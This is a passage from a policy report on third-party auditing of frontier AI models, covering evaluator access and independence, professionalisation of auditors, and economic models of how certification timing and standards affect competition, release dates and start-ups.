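| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

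METR's staff have Anthropic computers and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

These terms affect whether an evaluator will take part. An evaluator with less access is more likely to miss a fault, and if it cannot publish its doubts, people may blame it for a problem it noticed. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what reviewers published, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks. thezvi calls OpenAI's four assessors credible but argues that their November agreements give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

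Independence rules further shrink the supply of able certifiers. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, which is reasonable. But people who have built frontier models are among the best qualified to examine them, and many own shares in the companies they would assess. Evaluators could recruit more of these people if developers let departing staff sell their shares quickly.

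### Building a profession before the audits begin

Illinois will require its first audits from January 2028. An auditor that planned to start then would need a trained team by the end of 2027, but buyers have no reliable way to recognise a good auditor. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would build accreditation first for this reason.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 professionals and experts about turning AI auditing into a profession. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but not on how much of each or on who should accredit auditors. Some feared that formal standards would narrow what auditors examined. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people in separate specialities. This would suit frontier AI, because an expert in hacking may know nothing about pathogens.

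Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes a shared list of the skills auditors need, regular assessments of their competence, public registers and published disciplinary decisions. It would also require auditors to carry professional insurance, but only once insurers offer enough of it. Requiring insurance sooner could leave no auditor legally able to work.

The proposals would take different amounts of time. The periods below are rough estimates, counted from December 2026.

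| Proposal | What it would add | Likely time | Ready by January 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | A list of people or firms allowed to audit | 6–18 months where a law exists, as in California | Probably |
| Professional standards and accreditation | Common methods and a test of competence | 1–2 years for a basic version, 5 or more for a mature one | Basic version only |
| Donations or a voluntary pool | Salaries and computing power | 3–12 months | Yes |
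| Public budget or compulsory levy | Steadier income that developers cannot withdraw | 1–3 years, including legislation | Uncertain |
| Training new evaluators | More people able to do the work | 1–3 years, less for staff who leave AI companies | In part |
| Specialist insurance | A limit on what an evaluator can lose | 1–3 years | Uncertain |

A register of auditors is quick to set up, but it adds no expertise and could make weak auditors look official. Standards take longer to develop. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped create modern financial auditing, but Congress did not set up a national board to oversee auditors until 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. AI auditors can copy some of these institutions, but they can't get methods for testing a model from financial auditing.

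METR's experience suggests that extra funding would at first do little except raise salaries, although higher salaries should eventually attract more researchers from AI companies. A compulsory levy is worth the longer wait if it lets evaluators offer secure careers. Government bodies such as CAISI would also benefit from larger budgets, but they would recruit from the same small group of researchers, and few governments could match a salary of $503,000.

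If too few able auditors are ready in time, the effects will differ by law. Illinois companies must hire an auditor anyway, mainly to check whether they followed their own rules. Accounting and compliance firms could do much of that from documents, without the expertise to judge whether a company's tests were any good, so a shortage could lead to shallow audits. Audits under the FRONTIER Act could come late, because they wait until an IVO has room for the work. In Europe, some models could get no outside evaluation at all, because companies are excused if they look for an evaluator and can't find one.

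## What the timing of certification does to competition and release dates

When auditors are scarce, developers have to wait for them, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. How much it loses depends on how much releasing first is worth. Economists have begun to study this for AI, but mostly in working papers and preprints, so their results are provisional.

### When being first leads to early release

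*AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), models two developers that can each release a model now or test it first and release it later. An early release shows everyone whether the model is safe. If it is unsafe, the developer pays for one period of harm and withdraws it. A developer that waits runs a private test, which catches some or all unsafe models and never fails a safe one.

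A developer that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market when its competitor arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this in AI. Users provide data that improves the model, the company can use its own model to build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits.

An example with made-up numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose two developers each have a model with a 55% chance of being unsafe. The models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and the safety test is perfect. A safe model that has the market to itself earns 100 per period, and an unsafe one costs its developer 100 in liability, so releasing an untested model loses 10 on average in the first period. The first developer to release keeps 80% of the market.

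| Expected profit of one developer | Competitor waits | Competitor releases early |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 22.5 | 9 |
| It releases early | 26 | 17.5 |

The developers would do best together by waiting, but each earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release untested models and earn 17.5 instead of 22.5, even though a free and perfect test is available.

More generally, a head start is worth δ × P × (k − ½), where δ is the weight of the second period, P is the chance that both models are safe, and k is the share the first developer keeps. In the example this is 0.45 × 0.3 × 100 = 13.5, which is more than the expected loss of 10 from early release. If the head start were worth less than 5, both developers would wait. If it were worth between 5 and 10, each would do what it expected the other to do, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out.

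When tests are good, developers are more likely to release early if their technologies are similar, because a head start is valuable only if a competitor later arrives with a safe model. If the two models in the example were unrelated, the chance that both were safe would fall from 45% to 20%, and the head start would be worth only about 6. The developers might then be able to wait. Frontier developers use many of the same methods, so the case of similar models is probably more realistic.

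The chance of a model being unsafe need not be as high as 55%, because the argument requires only that releasing it untested has an expected loss. If a disaster cost the developer 99 times what a safe model earned, any chance above 1% would produce an expected loss. Competition also does not always lead to early release. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests, though no law required it to.

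### When developers wait for each other

Similar technologies can have the opposite effect when tests are poor. If two models share the same flaws, each developer can learn whether its own model is safe from the other's release, so each would prefer the other to release first.

Suppose the models are again identical in safety, but the chance that they are unsafe is 60%, the test catches only three quarters of unsafe models, and the first developer to release keeps 60% of the market. If its competitor waits, a developer earns about 7 by waiting and 4 by releasing early. If its competitor releases early, the developer earns 16 by waiting and 10 by releasing early. Both therefore wait and earn about 14 in total, when they would have earned 20 if one had released early.

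Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but entry is insufficient only in terms of the developers' profits. Society is better off if neither developer releases early when a disaster would do far more harm than developers have to pay for and the two periods matter about equally.

The model probably exaggerates how much developers learn from each other. It assumes that an unsafe AI model always causes a disaster in the first period, so one period without a disaster proves that an AI model is safe. If a flaw caused one disaster in 20 years, a competitor would learn little by watching for six months and would have less reason to wait.

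### What a compulsory check would change

Choi and colleagues would first set liability in proportion to the share of a safe model's benefit that developers keep, much like the charge in Henry and colleagues' model. Even then, competition can cause premature release, so they would also support open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reduce the advantage of being first, and fund academic research to make AI systems less alike. Where that is not enough, they think direct regulation such as the EU AI Act may be justified.

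The paper does not model a compulsory check before release, so the effects of one have to be inferred from the model's payoffs. In the first example, requiring both developers to pass the test before release would raise each developer's expected profit from 17.5 to 22.5 and remove a 55% chance of disaster. A developer could therefore support such a rule out of self-interest without wanting to exclude smaller competitors.

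The rule would have to cover both developers. If it covered only one, that developer would expect to earn 9 while its competitor released early and earned 26. A national law could have this effect if it delayed domestic companies but let foreign ones sell untested models to the same customers. Applying the law to every model sold in the country would help at home, but not in other markets.

A voluntary certificate would work only if customers valued it enough to make up for the profit a developer would lose by waiting for it. A developer that waited while its competitor released early would give up 8.5 in expected profit.

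A compulsory check might also leave developers racing to submit their models first. If examiners could handle only one model at a time, the first to pass would still get a head start, so developers would hurry to submit unfinished models. Examining competing models in parallel would reduce this pressure but require more experts, who are already scarce. Where developers are already waiting for each other, a check no better than their own tests would change little.

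### Rules for one part of the supply chain

A frontier developer often sells its model to other companies, which adapt it for hospitals, banks or law firms. A regulator could check the original model, the adapted product or both. The preprint *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak minimum standard that applies only to the adapted product can make that product less safe.

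In the simplest version of their model, a general developer raises the product's safety to some level and a specialist then adds more. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. In the table, the companies split revenue equally, and revenue equals the final level of safety.

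| Minimum standard | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. If the developer did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the developer would lose half its revenue. Once the law requires the product to reach 0.4, the developer can leave all the work to the specialist. The developer's share of revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves about 0.06 in costs, so its profit rises slightly.

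The 0.4 standard is an illustration calculated from the model's formulas. In the preprint's own example, the regulator sets a standard of 0.49, and the two companies then bargain over revenue. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the developer gets about 88% of the revenue. The drop is very small, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some standard just below the voluntary level reduces safety however the companies split revenue, as long as each gets some. A standard at or above the voluntary level cannot reduce safety in this way.

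Standards for both companies can leave both better off. Each would like the other to do more but can't trust a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise credible. In another example, with three specialists, a standard for the general developer alone slightly improved the safety of all three products. The audit laws in Illinois and Congress apply to frontier developers, so they are unlikely to backfire in this way. Certificates for finished products are more likely to backfire if they require less than companies would have done anyway.

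### Competition among companies that use the same model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026), an October preprint, reaches a more optimistic result. In its setup, several competing companies use the same supplier's AI model. When the model makes a mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice, the company using it is fined or loses reputation. Both the supplier and the companies can pay for more safety training.

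Competition leads each company to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. Suppose five companies sell close substitutes, rated 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical products, and doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each company would aim for about 1.9 times the safety training that would maximise the industry's total profit.

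More competitors don't always make products safer. With the same numbers, each company would aim for about 20% less training in a market of five companies than in a market of two, because competition also reduces the sales that would pay for it. The supplier may make up the difference, since its work improves every customer's product. But it may also invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of the benefit.

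In Tsoy's model, unlike the earlier one, a weak standard for the companies using the AI model does not reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and to the fact that it did not treat competition and bargaining directly. The formulas also suggest a more specific reason. Companies in Tsoy's model already add whatever training they need to reach a target, even without a law, so a standard below that target gives the supplier no new chance to leave the work to them.

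The answer depends partly on how specialists set their safety budgets. A hospital-software company that keeps testing until its product is good enough behaves like the companies in Tsoy's model. One that spends a fixed amount on testing, regardless of the quality of the AI model it buys, behaves more like the specialist in the model where regulation backfires.

Tsoy finds that standards for either the supplier or its customers never reduce total safety investment, but that very strict ones may drive the supplier out of the market or discourage companies from using AI. The result assumes perfect enforcement. It also excludes catastrophic risks, so it is relevant to a chatbot that misstates a refund policy but has little bearing on a model that could help someone build a weapon.

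### Certificates that few buyers understand

A developer that delays a release to get certified needs customers who notice the certificate. Zhang, Li and Bao's *AI as a Credence Good* (2026 preprint, not peer-reviewed) studies a certificate that is always accurate but that only some customers understand. In the paper, all customers can see a model's price and speed, but only those who understand the certificate will pay more for reliability.

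Suppose two developers split a market and earn 5 each. One of them could spend 1.6 on a more reliable model, which would be worth 12 more to a typical customer. The better model costs 3 more per customer to run, and it is slower, which each customer counts as a loss of 1. For simplicity, the certificate is free.

If a third of customers understand the certificate, the developer would still earn only 5 before paying for the upgrade, so it would not upgrade, even though society would gain 2.4 if it did. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap". If three quarters understood, the developer would earn 6.8 before that cost, and the upgrade would be worthwhile.

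A compulsory minimum standard avoids the trap because it does not depend on customers' understanding. In the example, requiring both developers to upgrade would benefit society by 4.8. The rule would be wasteful if customers gained little from reliability, as they might when using AI to suggest names for a pet. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer standards for particular uses, and note that liability can also help where customers understand little.

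A simple pass or fail result might solve the problem of customers not understanding certificates, but they could then trust the result too much. The model leaves out this risk because its customers ignore any certificate they do not understand. The untrustworthy websites that displayed TRUSTe seals presumably hoped visitors would trust the seals without understanding them.

### Certificates that are sometimes wrong

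Inaccurate certificates also affect prices. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025, preprint) studies two sellers whose certificates may be wrong. Suppose each product is equally likely to be worth 50 or 100. With accurate certificates, buyers will pay 50 more for a product certified as good than for one certified as bad. If the certifier gives a random answer one time in five, the difference falls to 40.

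Inaccurate certification can also help sellers by weakening price competition. Two equally good sellers with accurate certificates look the same, so they compete on price until neither makes a profit. An inaccurate certifier will sometimes pass one and fail the other, which lets the seller that passed charge more. Sellers still earn more with accurate certificates if buyers care only about average quality. But inaccurate certificates can be more profitable if buyers dislike a disappointing product more than they enjoy a pleasant surprise, as many people do.

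Shapiro and Vu tested this in laboratory markets. Sellers generally earned more with inaccurate certificates than with accurate ones. The difference was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and much larger when quality ranged only from 80 to 100. Sellers in the markets with inaccurate certificates also charged the highest prices.

This gives developers of similar models another reason to prefer a vague certifier, even if nobody pays for a lenient verdict. However, the experiment dealt with products whose quality affected only the buyer, so it did not include outsiders who might be hurt by a false pass.

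### A stricter badge on eBay

eBay offers evidence from a real market, although its sellers are very different from AI developers. In 2009, it replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that was harder to earn. The change removed badges from a larger share of sellers in some product categories than in others, and *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi, Spagnolo and Tadelis, 2023) used this difference to compare entry and quality across hundreds of categories.

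More new sellers entered where badges had become scarcer. Their average quality rose, and more of them were either very good or very bad. A likely reason is that a newcomer without a badge stands out less when many good established sellers don't have one either. Very good newcomers also had more to gain from eventually earning the badge.

Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared groups of nearly identical listings on eBay's British site in which the seller's badge status varied. The badge increased demand most when few other sellers in the category had one, when the market was crowded, and when the seller had a short record.

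These findings suggest that a strict certificate doesn't necessarily protect established companies, and that a little-known developer might gain more from one than OpenAI would. But eBay awards its badge for past performance, so newcomers must sell without it at first. A certificate based on tests before release could help a new AI developer sooner, because the developer wouldn't need a record of satisfied customers to earn it.

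The comparison is limited because an eBay seller without a badge can still trade, whereas a developer that fails a compulsory check cannot release its model. In a market with six developers, a badge also stops distinguishing any of them once all six have it.

### Whether early certification favours large developers

Audit fees alone are unlikely to keep a frontier developer out of the market. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the Illinois law, a limited audit at $600,000 would cost about 0.12% of revenue, and a moderate one at $1 million about 0.2%. The most intensive audits would cost 1% if they were priced at $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $30 billion would pay less than 0.02% for the same audit. The fees therefore weigh more on smaller companies, but they are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. These figures exclude staff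 time, security work and any changes the auditor demands.

Delays from certification could affect competition more than the fees do. A large developer can keep selling its current model while examiners study the next one, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. A start-up that spends $20 million a month would spend $60 million during a three-month review, before its first sale. A large developer may lose more in total from a delay, but it is much less likely to run out of money.

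The effect on start-ups therefore depends on how a law sets its threshold. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act use revenue thresholds, so they would not apply to a start-up that has released nothing and has little or no revenue. A threshold based on computing power, as in *Certified Safe*, could apply to a start-up before it had earned anything. But under a revenue threshold, a company with rich investors and no customers could train a very dangerous model without an audit.

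Other rules may favour established companies even if they don't depend on company size. A company with several models can use the EU's exemption for similarly safe models more easily than one launching its first. Large developers may also get an evaluator's time more easily, since they already work with METR and the few other groups able to do evaluations.

A certifier would have good reason to examine open-weight models more strictly, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But if stricter scrutiny kept many of these models off the market, it would weaken a source of competition that Choi and colleagues want to encourage in order to make early release less attractive.

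None of these studies measures how certification has affected release dates, prices or market shares in frontier AI. The models show how early certification could help or harm smaller developers, but not which effect is larger. Illinois could provide some of the missing evidence after January 2028 if researchers record release dates and audit costs for companies above and below the $500 million threshold. Even careful records may not settle the question, though, because so few developers are near that threshold.
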